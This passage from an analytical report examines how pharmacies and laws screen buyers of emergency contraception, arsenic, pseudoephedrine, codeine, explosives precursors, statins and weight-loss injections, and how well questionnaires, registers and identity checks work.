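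Eighty-three of the 100 pharmacies gave her a written checklist. Those pharmacies covered an average of 11.3 questions, compared with 6.5 at the others, but they correctly withheld the medicine no more often (20% of visits, against 23% without the checklist). Only 13 pharmacies without a checklist entered the comparison, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The checklist had no question about which kind of tablet she had missed, and staff asked her themselves at only about a third of the pharmacies that used it. At 11 of the 100 pharmacies, staff told her that she did not need the medicine and recommended it anyway.

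Langer and colleagues tested for a similar mistake by telephone. In 2024, eight callers rang 376 German pharmacies and said they were not sure whether they needed emergency contraception. Each was prepared to say that she had had sex the night before and forgotten that morning's pill. Less than 12 hours had passed since the pill was due, so she only had to take it late. Staff ended 54 calls early. In the remaining 322, they gave the right advice 44% of the time and recommended emergency contraception 49% of the time.

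Four of the 16 questions on the German checklist were enough to settle this case: why the caller wanted the medicine, which contraceptive pill she used, how many she had missed and when she had taken the last one. Staff asked each of the last three in fewer than half the calls. They most often asked how long ago she had sex, which usually matters a great deal but made no difference here.

Each additional relevant question that staff asked was associated with roughly five times the odds of correct advice. But in 10 of the 79 calls where staff asked all four questions, they still failed to give the right advice. The share of calls that ended in correct advice also ranged from 22% for one caller to 74% for another, although all eight callers used the same script, so something about the caller or the conversation mattered too.

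The two studies are consistent if the choice of questions matters more than the number. The customer's weight is missing from both the 16 German questions and the subjects that Schneider and colleagues list for the Australian form.

Staff in both studies mostly erred toward supplying the medicine. An unnecessary pill costs money and can cause headaches or nausea, but going without a necessary one can lead to a pregnancy. A pharmacist who is unsure therefore has some reason to recommend the pill.

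### The end of the Australian form

Australian pharmacists can supply emergency contraception only for a therapeutic need, so they have to ask some questions. Researchers writing in The Conversation found that most pharmacists used the Pharmaceutical Society's written protocol and tended to follow it rigidly. The protocol came with a checklist, and a pharmacist who used it was much less likely to forget to ask about other medicines.

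The Pharmaceutical Society of Australia's *Emergency Contraception (EC) checklist* (2013) also asked for the woman's name, whether her last period was normal and whether she had pain during sex. It listed four tick-box reasons for her request, one of which was sexual assault.

In The Medical Republic's *Emergency contraception checklist dropped*, Rosemary Isaacs, medical director of a Sydney sexual assault service, called that question distressing, particularly on a form with the woman's name on it. She said it does not help to ask about something "unless you can respond in an appropriate way", and doubted that a pharmacy could offer a private conversation about it. The form was never compulsory, but some women said staff had told them it was. One woman said a pharmacist had used it as a reason to refuse her male partner.

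A clinic can be better placed to ask. NHS Scotland's *Emergency Contraception* (2024) tells staff to first establish whether the sex was consensual, and directs them to a separate sexual assault protocol if it was not.

The Australian society first stopped recommending the form, and since 2022 its guidelines have discouraged pharmacists from using one at all. Some pharmacies took longer to change. Griffith University's *Supporting pharmacy best practice* (2023) mentions a patient who had recently had a bad experience with a checklist.

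Australian Pharmacist's *Emergency contraception* describes a survey in which the pharmacy researcher Safeera Hussainy and her colleagues asked more than 400 women what pharmacists could do better. The women's suggestions included more privacy and fewer questions. One woman described asking for the pill in front of a queue and then having to fill in the form standing at the counter. Hussainy advises pharmacists to ask permission before they start their questions and to explain that the answers can affect which pill they supply.

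Some pharmacists in Washington, D.C., thought a checklist could let teenagers write down what they were too embarrassed to say aloud, according to *Contraception and abortion information and care in community pharmacy for adolescents* (Assifi and Mazza, 2025), a review of 34 studies. A short form might do that if customers could fill it in away from the queue.

### Whether the consultation should be compulsory

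British campaigners want people to be able to buy the morning-after pill without talking to a pharmacist. In July 2026 the College of Sexual and Reproductive Healthcare called for shops to sell it alongside condoms and pregnancy tests. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Call to reclassify morning-after pill as general sales list item* (2026) reports that 61% of 2,115 adults in a YouGov survey supported shop sales and 15% opposed them. The survey also found that 43% thought the pill would be hard to get on a Sunday.

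Pharmacy organizations replied that staff check whether the pill is suitable, refer some women to other services and look out for customers who may be at risk of abuse. The clinical part of this argument has some merit. A woman who weighs 80 kilograms and picks up a packet of levonorgestrel may not know that the usual dose works less well for her, and she may never hear about the copper coil.

But many women do not hear about the coil from a pharmacist either. The British Pregnancy Advisory Service (BPAS), a charity then campaigning for open sale, sent a 22-year-old mystery shopper to 30 English pharmacies. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *More than half of women think emergency contraception should switch to OTC*, only six gave her details of the coil, the most effective form of emergency contraception, and none discussed future contraception. One pharmacist asked for identification,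 and another refused to sell because she had already used the pill once in the same menstrual cycle. In two cases, staff turned her away or told her to come back later. BPAS also said most pharmacists were kind and quick. In its poll of 1,001 women, 64% wanted the consultation to be optional.

Many women do go through with a consultation when the pill is free. NHS England's *Hundreds of thousands of women access free morning-after pill at NHS pharmacies* (2026) counts almost 305,000 doses between October 2025 and March 2026. That figure leaves out anyone who stayed away to avoid a consultation.

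### Age and the protection of minors

A 14-year-old who asks for emergency contraception may have an abusive older boyfriend, or may have nobody else to tell about an assault. Her age is a reason to find out whether she is safe and understands the treatment. The NHS Scotland guidance includes an extra form for clients under 16.

No Australian state or territory bars pharmacists from supplying emergency contraception to minors, according to Australian Pharmacist's *Where emergency contraception practice falls short*. The pharmacist has to judge whether a young customer is mature enough to understand the treatment and consent to it, a test known as *Gillick competence* after an English court case. An identity check would establish her age but not her maturity or her safety.

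Some pharmacists avoid making the judgment. The Medical Republic's *Unclear pharmacy guidelines a barrier to emergency contraception use* describes interviews with 17 Australian pharmacists, one of whom said he would refer young customers elsewhere to protect himself. He admitted, "I don't even know what the law is, to be honest". Such a referral may protect the pharmacist, but it delays the girl's access to a medicine that works best when taken early.

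Until 2013, customers in the United States aged 17 or over could buy levonorgestrel without a prescription if they proved their age, while younger customers needed a prescription. That year, the country removed the age check for Plan B One-Step, a leading brand. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that anyone could now buy it without photo identification, although other brands remained restricted at first.

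Pharmacies had often misstated the old rule. Before the change, researchers posing as 17-year-olds called 943 pharmacies in five cities. About half gave the wrong age limit, and all but 11 of those put it too high, according to Scientific American's *Pharmacies Mislead Teens on Morning-After Pill*. The error was more common in poor neighborhoods.

Wilkinson, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Access to Emergency Contraception After Removal of Age Restrictions*, repeated the exercise at 979 pharmacies in the same cities in 2015. Staff gave correct information about over-the-counter access only 51.6% of the time, not significantly different from the earlier result. At 8.3% of the pharmacies, they said the caller could not get the medicine under any circumstances. A study using 2022 data, reported in Lassen News' *California’s adolescents face barriers to emergency contraception at pharmacies*,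 found that about half of the community pharmacies surveyed in California prevented under-18s from buying levonorgestrel over the counter.

The evidence on health is mixed. Becker's Hospital Review's *OTC morning-after pill tied to 96% fewer related ED visits* reports a large fall in American emergency department visits related to emergency contraception. But Langer and colleagues note that research has not shown a clear drop in unintended pregnancies when women can buy the pill without a prescription.

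Making emergency contraception easier to buy does not always increase its use. In Britain, pharmacies began selling it in 2001, but the share of women who used it each year stayed at 7% to 8% from 2000 to 2002, according to the Guttmacher Institute. In Germany, sales have risen by 85% since 2015, when the country dropped the prescription requirement.

### Being overheard and going elsewhere

Fewer than half of the pharmacies in the BPAS exercise had a private consultation room. In 15 cases the shopper had to make an embarrassing request to at least two members of staff before she saw the pharmacist.

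Teenagers in the studies that Assifi and Mazza reviewed described staff who spoke too loudly and seemed to judge them. In one study across four American states, callers were asked intrusive questions in 3% of calls, less often than these complaints might suggest. Many teenagers liked pharmacies because their parents were less likely to find out than if they went elsewhere. In one American survey, 99% of respondents said the pharmacist had explained the medicine clearly.

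Assifi and Mazza found that embarrassment and a sense of being judged discouraged teenagers from using pharmacies for such services again. Simulated-patient visits cannot measure how many customers walk out or try another pharmacy, because simulated patients are instructed to stay until the end.

Some women avoid the counter by sending someone else. *A Nationwide Mystery Caller Evaluation of Oral Emergency Contraception Practices* cites a survey in which more than 82% of German pharmacies considered it a problem when a man or another third party asked for the pill. Hussainy tells Australian pharmacists that they may supply the pill to a partner or friend without speaking to the woman, and that a woman who does not want to discuss it in person can talk to them by phone.

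## Registers, identity checks and declared purposes

A pharmacist asks about blood pressure to protect the customer. With arsenic, pseudoephedrine and some industrial chemicals, the main worry is that the buyer will harm someone else or pass the product on for illegal use, which officials call *diversion*. Laws against this have relied on asking buyers what the product is for, on checking who they are and how much they buy, or on both.

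### The Arsenic Act of 1851

Until 1851, anyone in Britain could buy arsenic without giving a name. Grocers sold it, farmers dipped sheep in it, and households kept it to kill vermin. Bartrip (1992), in *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"*, quotes the statistician William Farr, who wrote that people generally asked for arsenic "to kill rats" but that he doubted it killed more rats than human beings.

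The *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851* made sellers fill in a register before handing over any arsenic. They had to write down the date, the quantity, the buyer's name, address and occupation, and why the buyer needed the arsenic or claimed to need it. The seller and buyer both signed the entry. A specimen entry printed with the Act shows a laborer named John Thomas buying five pounds to steep wheat.

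If the seller did not know the buyer, someone who knew them both had to witness the sale and sign too. Only adults could buy arsenic. A buyer who gave false information or a seller who did not record the sale in the register risked a fine of up to £20. Arsenic in prescribed medicines was exempt.

Sellers also had to color arsenic with soot or indigo. Buyers could get it uncolored, in lots of at least ten pounds, if they said they needed it for something other than farming and that the coloring would spoil it for that use. A poisoner could therefore lie about the purpose to get arsenic that was harder to notice in food. The Act did not require sellers to check what buyers said or to refuse anyone whose reason sounded unlikely.

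Many druggists already asked these questions. In a survey the Pharmaceutical Society, their professional body, took before the Act, 761 members said they sold arsenic, and almost all of them said they took precautions such as asking who the buyer was and what the arsenic was for. The Society blamed unqualified sellers for most of the danger, but it also wanted their trade. The Act still let grocers sell arsenic as long as they kept the register.

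Many sellers apparently did not comply with the Act. The toxicologist Alfred Taylor said in 1857 that he had never heard of a penalty under it, though an Accrington druggist had paid a £5 fine for selling uncolored arsenic to a minor. Some years later Taylor called the Act "a dead letter, so far as the public safety is concerned" and reported that shopkeepers were still selling uncolored arsenic and accepting "the most frivolous pretences" from buyers. Bartrip sees little reason to think the Act had much effect on the number of poisonings, most of which were probably accidents anyway.

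Enforcement was so poor that this history can't show what a properly kept register would have done. A poisoner who falsely gave "rats" as the purpose would still have left a signature, an address and perhaps a witness for the police to find. A Dorset coroner asked for compulsory registration in 1837 for this reason, complaining that without it justice was "too frequently defeated".

When Parliament extended the controls to other poisons, it still required the seller to record what the buyer said the poison was for, according to the text of the rule in The Gazette, the official journal. The Pharmacy and Poisons Act of 1868 also reserved the sale of many poisons for qualified pharmacists. This gave their Society a commercial reason to prosecute unqualified sellers, which supplied some of the enforcement that the arsenic law had lacked.

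### How an American pseudoephedrine sale works

The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 relies on photo ID, a logbook and a daily limit, and the logbook has no column for the buyer's purpose. According to DEA's *CMEA General Information* (2006), the buyer shows ID and signs the logbook, then the seller checks the name against the ID, adds the product and quantity, and hands the product directly to the buyer. The daily limit of 3.6 grams applies to all of a buyer's purchases combined, and a buyer may not knowingly purchase more than 9 grams in 30 days. The store keeps each entry for at least two years.

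A single package with no more than 60 milligrams is exempt from the logbook. Staff must be trained in the rules before making these sales.

The federal rules don't require buyers to give a reason, so someone who wants the drug for illegal use doesn't need to invent one. Lying about a name is riskier because a false entry can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, as a notice in or beside the logbook warns. Under the eCFR, stores may disclose the logbook information to the DEA and to state and local police, but nobody may use it except to enforce the law or recall a product.

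The limits are generous for one person with a cold. By the DEA's figures, 3.6 grams is 73 of the common 60-milligram tablets, and 9 grams is 183. An adult taking four a day would need about a month and a half to finish 183. A parent buying for a family with hay fever could reach the limit sooner.

A pharmacy with a paper logbook can't tell what a buyer has bought at other stores. Many states therefore require stores to send each sale to a shared electronic system, which adds up the person's purchases and prompts the clerk to refuse a sale that would exceed the limit. The clerk can override the refusal in some circumstances, such as a threat of violence. The largest of these systems is the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which the drug's manufacturers pay for. It blocked more than 13,000 sales in its first nine months in Washington state, according to *Tracking system stymies meth*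 (Harshman, 2012). That figure doesn't show how many of those buyers were criminals and how many had lost count of their tablets.

### Group buying and false documents

GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) examined whether the controls had reduced the number of illicit methamphetamine laboratories. Police reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, when states began to restrict sales, and about 7,000 in 2007. Officials attributed most of the decline to the restrictions. By 2010 the number of incidents was back above 15,000.

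Officials blamed the rebound partly on changes in how people made the drug and partly on *smurfing*, in which a group of people each buy the legal amount and pool it. Each purchase can be within the limit and under the buyer's real name, so an electronic system has no reason to block it. Kentucky introduced electronic tracking in June 2008, and incidents there rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. Oklahoma and Tennessee, the other two states that had used tracking the longest, also had more incidents in 2011 than when the restrictions first took hold.

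False documents were another weakness. In 2012 police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months. The tracking system had blocked only one of their transactions.

Police still used the records to build cases against people they already suspected, and one task force got an email alert when a person it was watching bought the drug. But officials in Indiana and Tennessee said that blocking sales had made investigation harder. Their older systems recorded excessive purchases but let them go through, which gave police an offense to investigate, whereas blocking a sale prevents the offense and leaves police without that lead.

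GAO's figures show that tracking was not enough to stop the rise in laboratories. It is hard to estimate how many there would have been without tracking, because GAO mostly compared each state with its own past.

### Prescription-only states

Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, Oregon from 2006 and Mississippi from 2010. Methamphetamine laboratory incidents in Mississippi fell by 66% from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. In Oregon, incidents had already fallen by nearly 63% between 2004 and 2005, before the prescription rule, and they kept falling afterward.

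Incidents also fell sharply in neighboring states without the rule, by 94% in Washington and 76% in California between 2005 and 2011. Part of the apparent fall in 2011 may reflect poorer reporting, because federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out that year and police had less reason to report them. GAO used a statistical model to adjust for other factors and found that Oregon's rule was associated with a drop of more than 90%. Two earlier analyses had not found such an effect. The policy paper *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* advised against promoting the rule nationally until someone had established what caused the declines.

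Buyers also crossed state lines. In less than a year, people with Oregon IDs made more than 30,000 pseudoephedrine purchases in neighboring states, and people with Mississippi IDs made more than 172,000 in the period for which records existed. Some of these buyers surely wanted it only to treat colds. But whenever Oregon police could trace the pseudoephedrine found at a laboratory, it had come from another state. Methamphetamine remained easy to get in Oregon because traffickers brought in the finished drug.

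Arkansas, which borders Mississippi, responded by allowing only people with an Arkansas or military ID to buy the drug without a prescription. It also required pharmacists to decide whether each buyer had a legitimate medical need, which is close to the rule in Perth. In response, Walmart stopped selling the drug there without a prescription.

Ordinary buyers bore some of the burden of the prescription rules. In Mississippi, pseudoephedrine sales and prescriptions together fell from almost 749,000 units in 2009 to about 191,000 in 2011, not counting over-the-counter sales at Walmart. Some of the missing units had probably been going to illicit laboratories. Others would have gone to people who decided not to see a doctor about a blocked nose, and GAO had no data to separate the two groups. Sales of phenylephrine, the usual substitute, did not rise. State pharmacy boards received few complaints,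 though nobody had surveyed consumers.

Both states have since dropped the prescription rule. The Consumer Healthcare Products Association (2021), a manufacturers' group that had long opposed such restrictions, welcomed Oregon's repeal as "a major victory for consumers". Since January 2022 Oregonians have been able to buy up to 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *HB 2648* requires pharmacy staff to enter the buyer's details in an electronic system before handing over the drug. Mississippi set a lower monthly limit of 7.2 grams. The local news site Our Tupelo reported that illicit producers had come to rely less on pseudoephedrine as alternatives became cheaper.

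### New Zealand's return to pharmacy sale

New Zealand made pseudoephedrine prescription-only in 2011. People rarely see a doctor about a cold, so doctors seldom prescribed the drug, and manufacturers let their product approvals lapse. It then became unavailable even to patients whose doctors would have prescribed it.

The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024) concluded that the restriction had not achieved its purpose. By a 2009 estimate, at least 10% of the country's methamphetamine came from pseudoephedrine from local pharmacies. After 2011, suppliers imported more of the finished drug, and frequent users reported that methamphetamine generally became cheaper and easier to get. The ministry expected that a return to pharmacy sale might increase local production but was unlikely to increase total supply.

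New Zealand changed its pseudoephedrine law in April 2024, and pharmacies were restocking the drug by May (Lynch, 2024, *Pseudoephedrine now back on New Zealand shelves*). Customers must now talk to a pharmacist, who records their name and address and can refuse the sale. The Ministry of Health describes this conversation mainly as a chance to give advice, including to people who, for medical reasons, should not take the drug. The questions this advice requires are about safety, and would be worth asking even if nobody diverted pseudoephedrine.

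When the ministry assessed the change, New Zealand had no electronic system for tracking purchases across pharmacies, so a pharmacist who relied on a local record could not see that a customer had already visited other pharmacies. The Pharmaceutical Society of New Zealand, the pharmacists' professional body, had asked for such a system and a compulsory conversation in *National Real-Time Monitoring System And Security Needed If Pseudoephedrine Sales Reintroduced*.

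The manufacturer Reckitt now wants to remove the conversation for small packs. News Wire's *Pseudoephedrine could go back on open pharmacy shelves* (2026) reports that the company applied to let customers pick up packs of up to 240 milligrams, the maximum daily dose for an adult, from pharmacy shelves. Larger packs would stay behind the counter. A government committee had the application on its agenda for 28 October 2026.

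### Codeine and the right answers

With codeine, pharmacies relied much more on what customers told them. Codeine is an opioid painkiller that can cause dependence, and pharmacies in several countries have sold it without a prescription in low-dose tablets that also contain paracetamol or ibuprofen. Taking too many of these tablets can also damage the liver or stomach. Staff usually ask what kind of pain the customer has, what else they have tried and how long they have been taking codeine.

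Suppose a man who takes 20 of these tablets a day asks for another pack. The pharmacist will probably refuse if he says he has taken them every day for a year, but will probably sell him the pack if he says he has had a bad back since yesterday and paracetamol hasn't helped. The man has heard the questions many times, and nothing in the shop contradicts his answers.

In interviews for *Over the Counter Codeine Dependence* (2010), an Australian study by Nielsen, Cameron and Pahoki, people who had become dependent said they knew which answers would get them the medicine. For *"I can't be an addict. I am."* (2013), Cooper recruited 25 people in the United Kingdom through online support groups and interviewed them, mostly about codeine. They had little trouble getting supplies, and some kept lists of pharmacies to visit in turn. Most had started taking the medicine for a genuine medical reason,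 so an account of pain could be partly true and still hide the problem. We can't learn from interviews like these how many dependent customers the questions stopped. Giving false answers on a web form is even easier than giving them to a pharmacist.

Cooper also interviewed pharmacists and counter assistants for *Surveillance and uncertainty* (2013). The assistants watched mainly for customers who came back too often. That can work in a village with one pharmacy, but in a city a customer can easily go elsewhere. Staff complained that they knew little about their customers and that pharmacies communicated poorly with one another, so a purchase history would have helped them more than another question about pain.

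In 2016 Australia's Pharmacy Guild, which represents pharmacy owners, introduced MedsASSIST, a database in which pharmacies could record codeine sales and see a customer's earlier purchases. Taking part was voluntary, so a customer could still go to a pharmacy that did not use it. The government made all codeine prescription-only from February 2018.

Cairns, Schaffer and colleagues found in *Codeine use and harms in Australia* (2020) that codeine poisonings reported to the country's largest poisons center and codeine sales both fell by about half after the change. This is better evidence for restricting supply than for any way of questioning customers. It also leaves out what happened to people with occasional migraines, who now had to see a doctor for tablets they might have been using safely for years.

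### Laws that still ask for a declared use

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 on explosives precursors uses purpose questions for chemicals that have ordinary commercial uses but can also go into homemade bombs. Members of the public can buy the restricted chemicals above set concentrations only if their country has a licensing system and they hold a license. The licensing authority considers the applicant's need, the legitimacy of the intended use and the applicant's background, including any criminal record. The shop then checks the license and the buyer's identity, and doesn't have to judge the buyer's reasons from a short conversation.

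Businesses can buy without such a license, but the seller must ask for:

- proof of identity from the person representing the business
- the business's name, address and line of work
- the intended use of the chemical

The seller need not repeat the check for a regular customer within a year, unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones. It must keep the information for 18 months.

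Unlike the shopkeeper of 1851, this seller must assess whether the stated use fits the customer's trade. If a swimming-pool company orders a chemical for treating water, the use fits, and the seller can compare the quantity with what such a company would normally need. If a bookkeeping firm gives the same reason, the seller has grounds to ask more. The answer is useful because the seller can check it against facts that are harder to invent, such as a registered business and its past orders.

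The regulation also lists behavior that can make a transaction suspicious. The customer may be unclear about the intended use, unable to explain it plausibly, unwilling to prove their identity, or insistent on an unusual method of payment. Buying an unusual quantity or combination of products can also be suspicious. None of these proves bad intent, since an honest buyer may explain a new hobby or business badly. A plausible explanation doesn't prove good intent either, because the buyer may have rehearsed it.

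A seller with reasonable grounds for suspicion may refuse the sale and must report it to the national authorities within 24 hours of becoming suspicious. The duty to report applies even if the customer leaves without buying anything, because someone who fails to convince one seller may try another.

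## When a questionnaire replaces the pharmacist

The shopkeeper who sold arsenic could at least see the buyer answering the questions. People can now get some medicines, or may soon be able to, by only filling in a form on a screen. The United States has written detailed rules for such forms, and researchers have tested one in a trial of a cholesterol drug. British online pharmacies have used similar forms to sell weight-loss injections, and some buyers have lied to get the drugs.

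### The American rule

To sell a drug without a prescription in the United States, a company normally has to show that people can choose and use it correctly from the label alone. Some drugs fail this test because the choice depends on a calculation, such as a risk score based on age, blood pressure and cholesterol. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (December 2024), the rule mentioned earlier, lets the company add a step for the buyer, which FDA calls an *additional condition for nonprescription use*, or ACNU.

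The company has to prove that the label alone is not enough, usually with studies in which consumers read it and decide whether the drug suits them. It also has to prove that consumers choose or use the drug correctly with the extra step in place. Drug companies and others complained that the first requirement would make them "fail first" even when the need for a questionnaire was obvious. FDA kept it because every extra step stops some people from getting the drug, but it accepts evidence other than a failed study of the company's own label. A company can't add a questionnaire just to give buyers more information. Nobody has to prove that a question on a pharmacy checklist such as WWHAM is necessary before staff can ask it.

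The application must also state what the buyer has to do, which answers qualify, and how the company will ask the questions, such as through a website, a mobile app or an automated telephone line. FDA expects the company's studies to include people with limited literacy in roughly the same proportion as in the adult population.

Many commenters wanted a pharmacist to talk to each buyer as well. FDA refused, saying this would limit access without making the drug safer to use. By law, a drug that is unsafe without a licensed prescriber's supervision must stay prescription-only, and FDA approves the others for sale without a prescription. The rule therefore does not create the pharmacist-supervised class that Britain and Australia have, and supermarkets and online shops could sell these drugs too.

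### What the buyer sees

The FDA explains the process with an imaginary product called Drug X. The package has a yellow banner with an instruction to complete an extra step and the warning "Do not take this drug without completing this step." The buyer goes to the company's secure website and answers questions about her health. The program then calculates her risk of a serious side effect and determines whether she can buy the drug, and she can't overrule the result.

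If her answers disqualify her, she cannot buy the nonprescription version. She can still ask a doctor for the drug if a prescription version exists, because the rule allows a company to sell both versions at once even when the tablets are identical. Someone who can't use the website can do the same.

Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs Transcript* (2026), the record of a public meeting held with the FDA, describes one company's plan for such a system. The system would tell a buyer who fails the screening not to use the drug and give her links to help her reach a healthcare provider. With her agreement, it would also check her medication history for interactions. That could help the woman on apixaban in the earlier example, who might not think of her blood thinner when a form asks about other medicines. The system would then add the new purchase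 to her record so that doctors could see it later.

A pediatrician at the same meeting worried about every manufacturer designing its own questionnaire. Someone who takes five medicines could face a different set of questions for each, and perhaps no program would have the full list of medicines. A pharmacist who knows the customer may better understand how the medicines work together.

FDA expects companies to guard against people who misrepresent themselves, for example by detecting bots, using unique user identification and asking buyers to affirm that their answers are true. It accepts that someone else, such as a caregiver, may legitimately fill in the form for a child or an older adult. User identification could make it harder for a rejected buyer to start again with new answers, but none of these measures shows whether the blood pressure a buyer typed in is real.

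Under the rule, if the seller's software miscalculates a risk score, the company must report the failure to FDA within 15 days of having the basic facts, even if nobody received the drug as a result. FDA can also require buyers to repeat the questionnaire, perhaps every three months, because a person's health and medicines change.

FDA had planned for the rule to take effect on January 27, 2025. After the new president ordered a freeze on pending regulations, FDA postponed the date to March 21, and the rule took effect in May. According to FDA's page on the rule, the agency has not yet approved any drug under it.

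The rule could still change. *Stakeholders ask FDA for more clarity, predictability for nonprescription drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Consumer Healthcare Products Association asked FDA to remove the provision that lets the prescription and nonprescription versions stay on sale together. Drug companies argue that competition from the prescription version weakens their incentive to develop a nonprescription one. But without the provision, a buyer who didn't pass the questionnaire might be unable to get the drug from a doctor. Moving more drugs out of prescription-only status also has political support. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said most drugs should be available over the counter.

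### The rosuvastatin trial

The drug most likely to test the rule is rosuvastatin, a statin, which lowers LDL cholesterol and with it the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Fewer than half of the people who should take a statin under medical guidelines do. Companies have tried and failed five times to bring statins to the American market without a prescription. PACE-CME's *Web application aids consumers in self-assessment of statin eligibility* (2024) explains that regulators were concerned people would take the drugs when they were unnecessary or even unsafe.

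AstraZeneca, which makes the rosuvastatin brand Crestor, sponsored a trial in which a web application made the decision. AstraZeneca's *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)* lists it as a six-month study for people aged 20 to 75, which ran from July 2021 to March 2023. Citeline's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step* suggests the results could support the first application under the new rule.

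The program asked for the user's demographic details, medical history, blood pressure and cholesterol results, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use*. It used these to calculate the person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and compared the result with treatment guidelines. Those who qualified could order 5-milligram tablets for home delivery. Most of the questions were about safety, though the risk score also showed whether the person could benefit from the drug.

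All 1,196 participants in the main analysis had passed the screening and ordered the tablets. Clinicians agreed with the program's first assessment in 90.7% of cases and disagreed in about 111. During treatment, 98% of participants used the drug correctly. Their LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5%, similar to the drop in patients with a prescription. Serious adverse events occurred in 27 participants, but the researchers attributed none of these events to the drug.

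The TACTiC trial had no comparison group. This matters little for the cholesterol result, because an earlier randomized trial had already shown that the same dose lowers LDL cholesterol more than a placebo. TACTiC adds evidence that people who bought the tablets through a website took them.

The 90.7% figure is harder to interpret. Cleveland Clinic notes that the trial focused on people likely to be suitable for a statin, which makes a high rate of agreement easier to achieve. If nine out of ten people who try a program are suitable, a program that approves everyone will be right nine times out of ten. We also can't tell from the figure how many suitable people the program turned away, since they never became buyers.

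Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Approach Shows Success in Pinpointing Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* reports on an earlier study of the same approach, in which the program denied access to a high percentage of ineligible consumers. This makes it less likely that the TACTiC program simply approved nearly everyone.

The sample was also narrower than the American public. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) gives a median age of 63. Women made up 39.6% of participants, 79.3% were White and 11.7% were Black. Only 4.1%, or about 49 people, had limited literacy, although the FDA's presentation at the 2026 meeting put the average American adult's reading level between fifth and eighth grade. The application was in English. Users also needed their cholesterol results, which not everyone has to hand. Mistyping a number could give them the wrong verdict.

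### Why these buyers had reason to tell the truth

Suppose a 58-year-old man fears for his heart because his father died of a heart attack. He uses a program like the one in TACTiC, which asks whether he has liver disease. If he hides that he does, he may get tablets that could harm him. The tablets won't make him feel better right away or change how he looks. He came to the website to protect his health, so an accurate result is more useful to him than a favorable one. If the program rejects him, he can still see a doctor.

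He may still forget a medicine or enter a cholesterol result from five years ago. A clearer question or a check of his medical records would help with such mistakes. Both remedies are meant for someone who is trying to give the right answer.

TACTiC did not measure honesty directly, so this explanation rests on what the participants had to gain. People in a trial may also be more careful than ordinary shoppers, because they know researchers are studying them. A few ordinary shoppers might lie to get a statin, such as someone whose doctor has refused to prescribe one, but the drug offers little to anyone who does not need it.

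### Buying weight-loss injections with a false weight

Weight-loss injections such as Wegovy (semaglutide) and Mounjaro (tirzepatide) reduce appetite. In Britain they are prescription-only, and their licenses generally cover adults with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, or at least 27 with a weight-related illness. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. *Everything you need to know about GLP-1s for weight loss* (Krol, 2026) cites an estimate that about 2.5 million people a month were getting drugs of this type privately at the end of 2025.

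Before the rules changed in 2025, some online pharmacies supplied the injections to customers who had only completed a questionnaire or sent photographs. A prescriber still had to approve the order, but might have no other information about the customer.

Suppose a woman is 1.65 meters tall and weighs 60 kilograms. Her BMI is 22, which is in the healthy range, so she doesn't qualify. If she types 85 kilograms instead, the form calculates a BMI of 31 and she does. The form can't detect the extra 25 kilograms, and she can easily look up the threshold before she starts.

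A photograph is only slightly better evidence. Pharmacy Business reports that an investigation by the broadcaster ITV found young people with a healthy BMI using AI and simple photo-editing software to make themselves look overweight. An ITV reporter sent doctored photographs to three online sellers, and all three supplied the injections. Three sellers are too few to show how common this is, and ITV may have chosen ones it expected to be lax. Some other sellers require a live video consultation or a photograph taken next to a scale.

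The consequences can be serious for someone with an eating disorder. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The big online pharmacy clampdown* describes one such man, who became weak and unwell after about five months on Mounjaro. One night his heart rate reached 150 beats a minute, and he went to the emergency department at four in the morning. Asking about eating disorders is a sensible safety check, but the illness may give a person a strong reason to deny having it.

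The sellers also had reasons not to check answers closely. According to Medical Brief, the regulator described reports that some online pharmacies set hourly targets for how many prescriptions staff should process. A prescriber working to such a target has little time to question an answer that looks acceptable. In the United States, FDA estimates that a company gains about $112 million a year in revenue when it moves a drug to nonprescription status, so a company writing a screening questionnaire could also profit from making it lenient. FDA addresses this by approving the questions and the qualifying responses before any sales begin.

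### Checking the answers

The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, changed its guidance on February 4, 2025. According to Chemist+Druggist's *New online pharmacy regs ‘effective immediately’ amid weight loss risks*, pharmacies had to comply at once. They must now independently verify a customer's weight, height or BMI before prescribing weight-loss drugs. They also can't prescribe high-risk medicines based on a questionnaire alone.

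BBC's *Pharmacies require stricter weight-loss jab checks* reports that pharmacies can no longer rely on photographs either. A prescriber can verify BMI in person, by video or from medical records. Pharmacists who ignore the guidance could have their fitness to practice investigated, and the General Pharmaceutical Council can impose conditions on a pharmacy, such as an improvement plan.

The methods differ in what they can establish:

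| Method | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no longer enough alone | A picture of the buyer or of a scale | The buyer can edit it or use somebody else's |
| Live video | The prescriber can see the buyer and ask follow-up questions | It is hard to judge weight on a screen without a scale |
| Visit in person | Staff can weigh and measure the buyer | Staff may not learn of an eating disorder |
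| Medical records | A weight that someone else recorded, and past illnesses | The entries may be old or incomplete |

Of these checks, only a medical record might reveal an eating disorder the buyer has not mentioned. But the pharmacy has to get access to the record, and that can create work for the buyer's family doctor. Pulse Today's *Online weight-loss prescribers issued new rules that could increase GP workload* raises this concern. Honest customers also give up time and some privacy for the checks.

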